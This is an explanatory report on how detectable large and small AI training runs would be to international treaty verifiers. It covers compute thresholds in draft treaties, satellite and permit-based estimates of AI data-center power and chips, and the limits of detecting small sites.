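# Large and small AI training runs: how detectable each will be to treaty verifiers by the mid-2030s

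## What a verifier would have to detect

Developers make modern AI systems by training them. A training run starts with data and a model, which is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Computers pass the data through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for weeks or months. Some researchers think future models trained this way could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction, and several groups have drafted international agreements that would ban training runs above a certain size or require inspections of them.

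How hard it is to detect a training run that a treaty forbids depends heavily on the run's size. The largest runs now need campuses that draw hundreds of megawatts or more. But better methods and chips keep reducing the hardware and power needed to reach any fixed level of capability, so a run that once filled a campus may later fit in an ordinary building. What verifiers can detect in the mid-2030s will depend on how large the biggest runs are and how far these requirements have fallen.

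### What a training run needs

The basic input is *compute*, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, or the capacity to do it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals. A training run's compute is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second.

AI training runs on specialised chips. Analysts usually count them in H100-equivalents, after the H100, a data-center chip from Nvidia. A large run splits the calculation over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so it also needs a fast network. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the building needs cooling equipment. (*IT power* means the electricity that the computers use, excluding cooling and losses.) A run also takes time, and up to a point a developer can use fewer chips by running them for longer, which matters a good deal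 for anyone trying to set a limit.

The first stage of training, pre-training, produces a model's general abilities and usually takes the most compute. Post-training then adapts the model to particular tasks. Running the finished model, called inference, mostly uses the same chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines a training run broadly, as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, which excludes inference.

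### Why the proposals count operations

Scher and colleagues admit that counting FLOP is a second-best choice. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that with confidence before the model exists, whereas a regulator can estimate compute beforehand. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests of a model's dangerous abilities miss the kinds of failure nobody has thought of. They also considered other hardware measures, such as memory speed and the bandwidth between chips, and judged them too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger.

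AI chips are also more practical to track than ideas, because inspectors can count them. The chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls pre-training compute "a highly imperfect proxy for risk", because danger can also come from post-training or from running an existing model. A FLOP count also needs a rule about number formats, since chips can do more operations per second with shorter numbers. Scher and colleagues would count the operations actually done or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so that a developer gains nothing by switching formats.

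### From FLOP to chips and megawatts

A *compute threshold* is the number of FLOP, or of chips in one place, above which an agreement forbids or monitors training. To see what a given number of FLOP looks like on the ground, one needs a single formula:

total FLOP = chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

An H100 is rated at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 10^15. A training run gets only a share of that speed, called its utilisation, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, one H100 running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) contributes 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

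Dividing a threshold by that figure gives the number of chips. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 290 H100s, and a run of 10^27 needs about 290,000. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip for the whole facility, including cooling and losses, the smaller run draws about 0.4 megawatts and the larger about 380. The true power could be up to a quarter lower. Scher and Thiergart estimate about 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s, or 1.2 kilowatts each, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives roughly 10 megawatts for 10,000, or 1 kilowatt each.

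The other assumptions can change the answer further. A state willing to wait a year instead of 100 days can reach 10^24 FLOP with about 80 H100s and 0.1 megawatts. If it manages its chips badly and gets 20% utilisation, it needs twice as many. Newer chips have better *hardware efficiency*, meaning they do more calculation per watt or per dollar, which also reduces the size of the site. A FLOP threshold therefore corresponds to a particular size of site only for an assumed chip, utilisation and deadline.

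### The limits in published proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware by international agreement. Four specify thresholds, and the rest deal mainly with verification methods.

The strictest proposal is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. Its ban on post-training starts at 10^23 FLOP and covers any further training of models that predate the agreement. At the lenient end, Koopmanschap and Barten list two plans that would prohibit runs above 10^27 FLOP and require licensing from 10^25, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and a proposal by Anthony Aguirre.

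They also list 10^25 as the threshold for a ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, but the context doesn't support that reading. Al Ramiah and colleagues do want to stop runs above some threshold, but they mention 10^25 as an example of the figures that regulatory proposals often cite, and they describe the consequence of crossing it as "higher scrutiny".

| Total FLOP | H100s for 100 days | Facility power | Limit at this level |
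|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 3 | 4 kW | Monitoring starts (Scher and colleagues) |
| 10^23 | 29 | 38 kW | Ban on post-training above this (Scher and colleagues) |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 MW | Ban on training above this (Scher and colleagues) |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 MW | Licensing starts (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre); example of a ceiling (Al Ramiah and colleagues) |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 38 MW | None |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 380 MW | Ban on training above this (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) |

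Some proposals also limit how much capacity can be kept in one place. Scher and colleagues would require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a *declared site*, a data center that a state has reported to the verifiers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at 1.3 kilowatts each, draw about 21 kilowatts. Chips count as a cluster if they are in the same building or joined by a fast connection, so three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit.

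The 16-chip rule is meant to make a large illegal run impractically slow on uninspected hardware. By the formula, 16 H100s at 40% utilisation need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the rule achieves this for the main ban. It is less effective for the lower limits, because the same chips reach the post-training limit of 10^23 in about six months and 10^22 in 18 days. (Scher and colleagues give about one week for 10^22, which implies chips working near their full rated 16-bit speed.) A patient violator could break both lower limits without owning enough chips to attract an inspection.

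The two permissive plans also cap computing speed. Koopmanschap and Barten list caps of 10^19 FLOP per second for Miotti and colleagues and 10^20 for Aguirre, equivalent to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A cluster at the lower cap would take nearly eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and one at the higher cap would take about 290 days.

### Nobody knows where the danger starts

The prohibitions in these plans differ in scale by a factor of a thousand. By the ratio Scher and Thiergart use, that is the difference between the electricity use of roughly 350 American homes and that of 350,000. Verifiers' work would be quite different at the two ends of this range.

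No existing measurement can settle which end is right, because nobody knows how much compute a given dangerous capability requires. Scher and colleagues say so and call the numbers in their draft best guesses. They chose 10^24 because it is slightly below the compute used to train strong open models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24, and because it leaves some margin for better methods. They did not consider those models dangerous. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24.

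It is hard to narrow the range by looking at the training compute of the most capable systems, because developers have not published it for the closed frontier models of 2026, and outsiders have confident estimates for only some of the earlier ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP.

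### Two kinds of run, moving apart

A *frontier-scale run* is a training run among the largest of its time, and the size of such runs rises from year to year. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI compute, that the compute used to train top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years, or about 4.5 times a year.

A *threshold-level run* is the smallest training run that reaches a given dangerous capability. Its size falls as *algorithmic efficiency* improves, meaning that researchers find ways to reach the same performance with less compute. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate of a threefold improvement per year. On that estimate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024.

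Suppose a capability first appears in a frontier run of 10^27 FLOP and both rates hold, which is far from certain. Three years later, frontier runs use about ninety times as much compute, while reproducing the original capability takes one twenty-seventh of the compute it first required. On the same H100s, the facility needed for that capability shrinks from 380 megawatts to 14.

The training runs a verifier must watch depend on the agreement's aim. At any given time, more compute still produces better models, so the actors with the most compute are likely to keep the most capable systems. If states mainly want to know that no rival is pulling ahead, Scher and Thiergart suggest, it may be enough to watch those actors. If states want to prevent anyone from ever developing a particular capability, verifiers have to track the smallest runs that could produce it, even as the compute required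 falls.

### Finding a site, counting its chips, knowing what they do

Detecting a training run involves three separate tasks, and evidence that settles one may be little help with the others.

A verifier would first have to find the site. An *undeclared site* is a data center that a state should have reported but did not. Other states can look for one using *national technical means*, their own tools for watching from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence. These tools detect a building, its cooling equipment or its electricity supply. Even a building that is clearly a data center may hold no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a figure that more than 80% of data-center electricity in 2024 went to work other than AI.

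The second task is to count the chips. Wasil and colleagues propose measuring the energy that reaches a site and converting it into an approximate number of operations. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, a facility that draws 38 megawatts could hold about 29,000 H100s. It could also hold fewer H100s and many ordinary servers, or newer chips with several times the capacity. Wasil and colleagues warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. A verifier can instead trace chips from the factory through sales records, but may then learn that a state owns 5,000 chips without learning where they are.

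The third task is to determine what the chips are doing. A data center can switch from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model without any change to its roof or its number of chips. In a scheme Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator records its chips' activities, the verifier checks the records (for example, by re-running part of the declared work), and the operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. By the formula above, 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, so the unexplained hours across all of a state's sites would have to total well below that.

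Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work differently, by where the chips come from: existing chips in hiding, newly made chips, and chips already under inspection. Their division suits treaty design because each group needs its own rules. The division into site, chips and use is more helpful for judging evidence. A satellite image of a 380-megawatt campus is almost enough to identify the site and gives a rough idea of the chips, but it shows almost nothing about their use, however large the campus is.

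## Tracking the largest AI campuses from outside

The biggest sites should be the easiest to find, and much of what the public knows about them comes from Epoch AI. In November 2025 it opened a free database of large AI data centers, compiled from satellite images, permits and company documents. The database covered 13 American sites at launch (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By the end of November 2026 it listed 99, still mostly in the United States, with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI's analysts buy their images from commercial suppliers, so the database roughly shows what a verifier could learn without spies or inspectors.

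### From a news story to a chip count

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media posts as the main leads for finding data centers. Analysts then use satellite images to find the exact location. In one case, after the New York Times reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, the analysts searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land, found large buildings on it, and recognised the design from an Amazon site they had already studied in Indiana. They also found an Amazon and a Microsoft data center by chance while looking for one of Meta's in a business park in New Albany, Ohio.

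A large data center can look much like a warehouse from above. To tell them apart, the analysts look for a combination of cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. Chinese substations are often inside their own buildings, but the cables coming out are still visible.

Permits provide much of the remaining information. Diesel backup generators pollute, so an American data center normally needs an air-quality permit, and local governments often put these permits online. The permit lists the number and power of the generators. Builders often install enough generators to run the whole site during a power cut, so their total capacity roughly indicates the site's power demand. At the largest sites, however, this method increasingly underestimates demand. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned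 buildings and the owner's name.

The analysts then estimate power from the cooling equipment, which has to carry away the chips' heat. They fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses a unit's type, floor area, and number and diameter of fans to predict how much heat it can remove. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model estimates their combined heat-removal capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

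Two formulas lead from there to the chips:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × equipment overhead)

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The equipment overhead covers processors, memory, networking and other hardware around the AI chips, and the analysts set it at 1.74 for chips other than Nvidia's. Images can't show the type of chip, so unless the company discloses it, the analysts infer it from the chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. Finally, they multiply the number of chips by each chip's speed at 8-bit operations and divide by the speed of an H100.

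Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the first building of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, at 103 megawatts of IT power and 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or about 2.1 kilowatts per chip. Each chip does about 2.5 times the work of an H100, so the building counts as 127,000 H100-equivalents.

### How wrong the estimates can be

According to Epoch AI, an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A site listed at 1,000 megawatts could easily be using 750 or 1,300. The error could in principle be larger, because the same cooling unit can remove twice or half the predicted heat depending on how the operator runs it. In the two cases where the analysts learned the true cooling capacity, their estimates were almost exact, and elsewhere the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of a reference value. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's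 accuracy, because the analysts had tuned it on the same reference data.

Estimates are better where several kinds of evidence overlap. For the Abilene campus, six estimates of total facility power per building ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the final figure was 147.

Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can make the estimate badly wrong. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for one building. They noticed the error because the figure was absurd for a building of that size. An error that produced a plausible figure would be much harder to catch.

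The type of chip also adds uncertainty. These are the three largest sites by IT power in Epoch AI's table as of 30 November 2026. A Chinese site from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November, is included for comparison. The figures in the last column come from simple division.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | IT power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 0.8 kW |
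| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.3 kW |
| Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.8 kW |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 kW |

New Carlisle uses more power than Abilene but does less computing, because Amazon fills it with its own Trainium2 chips. A megawatt at Abilene supports about two and a half times as much compute as a megawatt at Horinger. Misidentifying the chips could therefore distort an estimate of a campus's compute more than misjudging its power use.

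The figures also go out of date quickly. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, second to New Carlisle. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was then adding a third building, which Epoch's analysts expected to bring the site to 1,531 megawatts in February 2027. Part of that building may have started operating early.

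### Where the numbers for the largest sites come from

The analysts had an unusually good source for Colossus 2 in SpaceX's share prospectus, which listed the chips and megawatts of each stage of the site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* bases its August estimate of 946 megawatts on that filing and checks it against the images, which show cooling that could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and gas turbines that could support about 900.

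The cooling method doesn't work at New Carlisle, even though the site draws about a gigawatt, because Amazon cools the buildings directly with air and has no external cooling equipment to measure. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies instead on regulatory filings, chip efficiency and press reports, including an interview in which the head of Amazon's cloud business mentioned about 500,000 chips. For the newest buildings, it uses a rule of thumb that they open five months after the roof is complete, plus an allowance for unfinished equipment.

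A state filing gave the expected completion date of one building at Abilene. In September 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 megawatts, had been delivered to the customer. Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around 1 November, based on how long the earlier ones took.

At all three sites, key numbers came from the builder or from paperwork that US rules require. The images mostly helped date the buildings and check whether the claims were plausible. They also show capacity rather than actual use, and Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60 to 80% of capacity.

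### Fast growth, visible construction

In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the compute of the largest known site had grown 3.3 times a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The record rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. The trend rests on only ten observations, several of them of the same site at different stages, and each has an uncertain size and date. When Epoch varied the sizes and dates at random within plausible errors, it mostly got growth rates between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every five to ten months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covered a broader set of systems, had found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months.

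Extending the fitted line to the end of November 2026 gives about 1.46 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly the latest figure for Colossus 2. The analysts expected no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

Electricity supply grows more slowly than computing capacity because each new generation of chips does more per watt, so a verifier who measures megawatts sees only part of the growth in capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the record in IT power.

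Large AI campuses take time to build, which helps outside observers track them. Among the sites in the 2025 launch article, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Epoch AI dates the start from visible land clearing or a permit. By default, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, and it postpones that date if cooling or power equipment is still missing.

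In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted that five American sites would pass one gigawatt of facility power between January and July 2026. By its own later estimates, New Carlisle reached that level around March instead of January, Colossus 2 by June instead of February, and Abilene around November instead of July. Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's site near Atlanta had 676 and 636 megawatts of IT power in late November, which the usual conversion puts below one gigawatt of facility power. The forecasts were right about the sites but optimistic by months, and the prediction that Colossus 2 would lead in 2026 with 1.4 million H100-equivalents was nearly exact.

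A campus can approach the proposed limits on training compute before it reaches a gigawatt. At Colossus 2, builders began clearing land next to an existing building in February 2025, and by October the site was running the equivalent of 278,000 H100s. That is nearly enough to perform 10^27 FLOP, the limit in the most permissive proposals, in a 100-day run. Verifiers would have had less than eight months' warning.

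### Catching builders out: Ajman and Memphis

Satellite images are more useful to a verifier if they can contradict builders' announcements as well as confirm them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives two cases where overhead images contradicted the official account. Its method is similar to that of Epoch AI's database, which its author had worked on, but the two cases are evidence in their own right.

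The company Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, in October 2024. It said that work had begun, and a free satellite image from the day before confirms this. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the "steel structures" were complete, though it may have meant something narrower by the phrase. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, with bare ground to the east, and the steel neared completion only around August. Khazna had first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025. It later moved the end of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

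The Memphis case concerns Colossus 1, the older neighbour of Colossus 2. xAI, as the company was then named, could get permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12, fewer than the 15 the authorities had approved by then.

Of the two cases, Memphis is closer to what treaty verifiers would do, because someone counted the turbines and found more than the limit allowed. But the photographs came from a flight commissioned for the purpose, over a known address in a country where private aircraft can fly over a factory. The author thinks purchased satellite images would have worked as well, which seems right for counting turbines.

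Power was harder to measure. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 1 reportedly ranged from roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with an expected 300. By June 2026, Epoch AI put the site's IT power at 340 megawatts.

In both cases the analysts knew where to look. A May 2024 image of the Ajman site shows some storage units and two fenced construction yards, but nothing that suggests a data center. The author considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, because even very large ones can have generic-looking buildings.

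### Horinger: fewer documents, different chips

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is a better test of how well the method works without American paperwork. Epoch AI had seven high-resolution images of it by August 2026. Builders cleared land in three zones in October 2023. The images showed that only two later received enough cooling for AI chips, so the analysts treated the third zone's buildings as ordinary and left them out.

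The analysts could also tell roughly which buildings were running. A satellite camera records colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the picture. They found these smears over the cooling towers of three buildings, along with condensed water vapour at one and parked cars at another, and concluded that all three were operating by August 2026.

Xataka, a Spanish technology site, gives more of the calculation in *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, its account of the analysis. Four buildings have dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts. The substation can deliver 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230, so the cooling, substation and generators all suggest a similar size. The analysts inferred the chips from Huawei's sales, estimating about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

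The final figure combines evidence from images with the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger zone, about 76%. Multiplying the 286 megawatts of capacity by that share gives 217, close to the 216 projected once the fourth building opens. The same adjustment lowers the estimate for the three running buildings from about 224 megawatts to 170. The fourth building's opening date comes from a local government notice.

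The inference about chips could also be wrong. Xataka cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's. If Huawei had filled the same halls with Nvidia's chips, they would hold around 200,000 H100-equivalents, and the building would look the same from above. Verifiers would need sales records, rather than satellite images, to judge whether a state could obtain that many chips unnoticed.

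Official figures can help if verifiers know how officials counted. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026), a report by journalists from the news agency EFE who visited the zone, cites local authorities' figures of 62 data center projects and about 146,000 petaflops of installed AI capacity. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second. Epoch AI credits the Huawei campus alone with 160,000 petaflops at 8-bit precision, more than the reported total for the whole zone. The figures are consistent if the authorities counted 16-bit operations, which such chips perform about half as fast. The campus would then account for a little over half of the total. A treaty declaration that omitted the number format could cause the same confusion.

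### What heat can add

Photographs in ordinary light show construction better than operation. Spinning fans and full car parks are indirect signs that a data center is running, and at Abilene the analysts often had to estimate timing from how long earlier buildings had taken. Thermal cameras record heat directly, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine when a data center has started up and to identify its cooling and power equipment.

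This would mainly help a verifier distinguish a working hall from an empty or idle one. It would be most useful at places like New Carlisle, which have no external chillers to count. A verifier still couldn't tell from the heat whether the chips are training a model or running one.

Drones have to fly near the site, which a state hiding something is unlikely to allow. Satellites don't, but their resolution is coarser. The Federation of American Scientists report mentions HotSat-2, a commercial thermal imaging satellite launched in March 2026 that can distinguish features down to 3.5 metres. That is fine enough to pick out a building and probably a bank of chillers. The report lists the thermal study of data centers from orbit as future research, so its value for estimating power use is still unproven.

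### Would a secret campus stay secret?

In November 2025, the database covered 13 sites, which held about 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide. The database's share rose to 26% in March 2026 and 44% in September. Epoch AI put it at 46% on 3 December, with a 90% interval from 30 to 79%. The interval is wide because the worldwide total comes from estimates of chip sales.

The 46% figure is not the chance of finding a given site, because the analysts concentrate on data centers that opened in 2024 or later and that will reach about 100 megawatts, with a lower bar outside the United States. Much of the missing half is probably in older or smaller buildings that they never looked for. They think few sites are larger than the ones they know about, but they admit they may have missed a large one abroad, and nobody has a complete list to check against.

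Epoch AI argues that the massive chillers a large AI data center needs are hard to hide. If so, a state could not repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built whole towns in the 1940s to make the first atomic bombs. There were no satellites then, but today free low-resolution images of most places appear every few days. The campuses are also large. Epoch AI measured 3.5 square kilometers at Abilene and 11 at Meta's planned Hyperion site in Louisiana.

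Local residents and job advertisements also reveal such projects. In Horinger, the EFE journalists met a travelling barber who cuts construction workers' hair and a taxi driver who had noticed more business travellers. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, advertised a job for a data center engineer in Ulanqab, which observers took as a hint of a new site there, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026).

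However, none of these builders was trying to hide. Huawei announced its campus, American firms promote theirs to investors, and DeepSeek published the advertisement. A state that wanted secrecy could keep permits unpublished, silence the local press and keep its contractors off the internet, which would remove most of the leads analysts start from. Even without such efforts, important facts stay unknown. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a 221-megawatt site, larger than Horinger, but identifies ByteDance only as the possible owner of its chips.

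External chillers have also become a less reliable sign of a large AI campus. New Carlisle shows that a gigawatt campus can do without them. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips get hotter, but Chinese builders are trying other arrangements. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* reports that air-cooled and liquid-cooled servers at the Galaxy campus in Ulanqab share one water loop, which removes the need for a conventional central chiller plant. The campus must still release its heat, but it may do so through equipment that the current model can't be applied to.

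A large AI campus does not need several square kilometres. Colossus 1 fits 340 megawatts into 0.39 square kilometres. It has two-fifths of Abilene's power on about a ninth of the area.

Campuses of several hundred megawatts or more would probably be hard to hide from verifying states that have their own satellites and intelligence services. A state that hid the chillers would still have to explain the power lines or the power plant. National technical means are also far better than anything a small institute can buy, so a state should find at least as many unhidden sites as such an institute does. But this judgement is based on the physical size of the campuses. The database can't confirm it, because it contains no known case of a builder who tried to conceal a campus and failed.

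The size of the smallest site the method can detect in practice matters more for a strict treaty. A data center with 100 megawatts of IT power and recent Nvidia chips has the computing power of about 120,000 H100s, enough to perform roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That is 400 times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

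## Tests of how small a site can be found

The strictest draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A site that can complete a run of that size in 100 days draws 0.3 to 0.4 megawatts, depending on the power assumed per chip, which is less than a thousandth of what the largest campuses draw. Somewhere between these sizes, a data center stops looking different from an ordinary building, but few people have tried to find out where. The public evidence is mainly a small test on satellite images, a broader analysis that relies on that test, and a study of data centers on the seabed.

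### Four missed sites

In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a classifier, a program that sorts satellite images by whether they show a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. The four it missed had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. A note in the data describes one of the 0.5-megawatt sites as a small university cluster.

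The four misses are consistent with small sites being hard to recognise, but they are too few to measure how hard. A program that recognised half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so 10 is only a round number at the top of that gap, and the program might start to fail at 4 megawatts or at 9.

The perfect score above 10 megawatts is stronger evidence the more sites it covers, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number. A program that misses a share *m* of large sites will still recognise all *n* sites in a sample with probability (1 − *m*)^*n*. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a program that misses up to 26% of large sites. With fifty out of fifty, that limit would fall to about 6%.

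They also don't report how often the program mistook an ordinary building for a data center. This is a serious gap, because a program could find every data center by labeling every building as one.

Searching a country for a data center is also harder than recognising one in an image. Epoch AI's analysts mostly start from news and documents, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes them warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in either. They add that many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of AI compute. Coverage from a search that depends on leads therefore becomes patchy at around ten times the size at which Clymer's program failed.

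A program that scanned every building would not need leads. Buskirk (2016), in *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, had already trained classifiers to do this, tuning them for accuracy, the share of images they label correctly. Accuracy is a reasonable target in a laboratory but misleading in a national search. If one building in 10,000 is a data center, a program that labels no building as a data center is 99.99% accurate.

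### From cooling towers to a shipping container

Koopmanschap and Barten used mainly manufacturers' designs and American government statistics on commercial buildings to work out what an observer could see at sites of four sizes. They assumed about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which makes their power estimate for each site about a quarter lower than it would be at 1.3 kilowatts.

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws about 100 megawatts. It may also have massive chillers like those Epoch AI looks for at large sites, which few ordinary buildings have. The closest matches in power use are industrial. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each, and individual mines reach 500. Smelters and chip factories also draw large amounts of power around the clock.

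A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, sheds its heat through rows of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant, which only make economic sense above 5 to 10 megawatts. The building can be small, about 2,000 square metres. The combination of a small building and large cooling equipment reveals the site, because only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

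The United States has millions of smaller buildings, so three percent of them is still a lot. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that data center towers are tall and stand on the ground, while some commercial buildings have smaller units on the roof. This difference should rule out many of the look-alikes, but they don't estimate how many would remain.

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 megawatt and is small enough not to need cooling towers. Manufacturers' designs for this size use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that sit on the roof or on a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices use the same equipment. Central chillers serve 3% of American commercial buildings but 19% of the floor space, so an observer would see them on many larger buildings.

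A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container and draws about 100 kilowatts. Two to six cooling units inside the container release heat through outdoor condensers that look like those of ordinary air conditioning. Packaged air-conditioning units of this sort cool 43% of American commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nothing visible from outside would distinguish the site.

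They also compare each size with the number of known data centers, using estimates from *Compute at Scale*, a 2023 report by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. The compute figures in the table are based on an assumed 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Facility power | FLOP in 100 days | Typical cooling | Data centers worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3.5 × 10^26 | Large external plant | No estimate |
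| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3.5 × 10^25 | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.5 × 10^24 | Air-cooled chillers | No direct estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3.5 × 10^23 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The range for data centers above 10 megawatts is a 70% confidence interval. Pilz and Heim thought it was probably too low because their data left out Chinese facilities and many companies' private data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that there are between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers above 1 megawatt. The lower end should strictly be 335, since the count above 10 megawatts could be that low.

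At 1 kilowatt per chip, a violator would need a site of about 0.3 megawatts for 10^24 FLOP, which is smaller than any of the four sites that Clymer's program missed. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the ceiling in the most permissive plans, would need about 290 megawatts, far above the sizes at which recognition starts to fail.

### Why the limit is put at 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are "mostly detectable" down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that. They base this on Clymer's results and on how cooling equipment changes with size. The cooling argument is stronger because it explains why size should matter and, unlike Clymer's results, doesn't depend on four images. But it assumes that builders use standard designs. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, for example, draws a gigawatt without any external chillers,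 which are the most useful clue.

They caution that the figure rests on a single open-source analysis, which shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts but doesn't establish the smallest detectable size. More effort might reveal smaller sites.

Other methods of detection, such as checking electricity records, also get weaker as sites shrink. Most commercial buildings use more electricity by day than by night, while a data center's demand is nearly constant. A utility company would notice a constant 10-megawatt load, but the customer might be a paper mill or a chemical plant. At 1 megawatt, it could also be a cold-storage warehouse or a telephone exchange, and at 100 kilowatts there are millions of similar customers. Verifiers would need the utility's cooperation to get these records, which don't cover electricity that a site generates for itself.

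Aircraft can photograph details a few centimetres across and view a building from the side, which would help a verifier identify equipment. But a small site's chiller looks like a supermarket's from any angle, and a state can close its airspace.

Intercepting communications has limited promise because almost all of the enormous amount of data that chips exchange during a training run stays on the site's internal network. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the site, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for finding one. They could be useful for underground sites, which cameras can't see.

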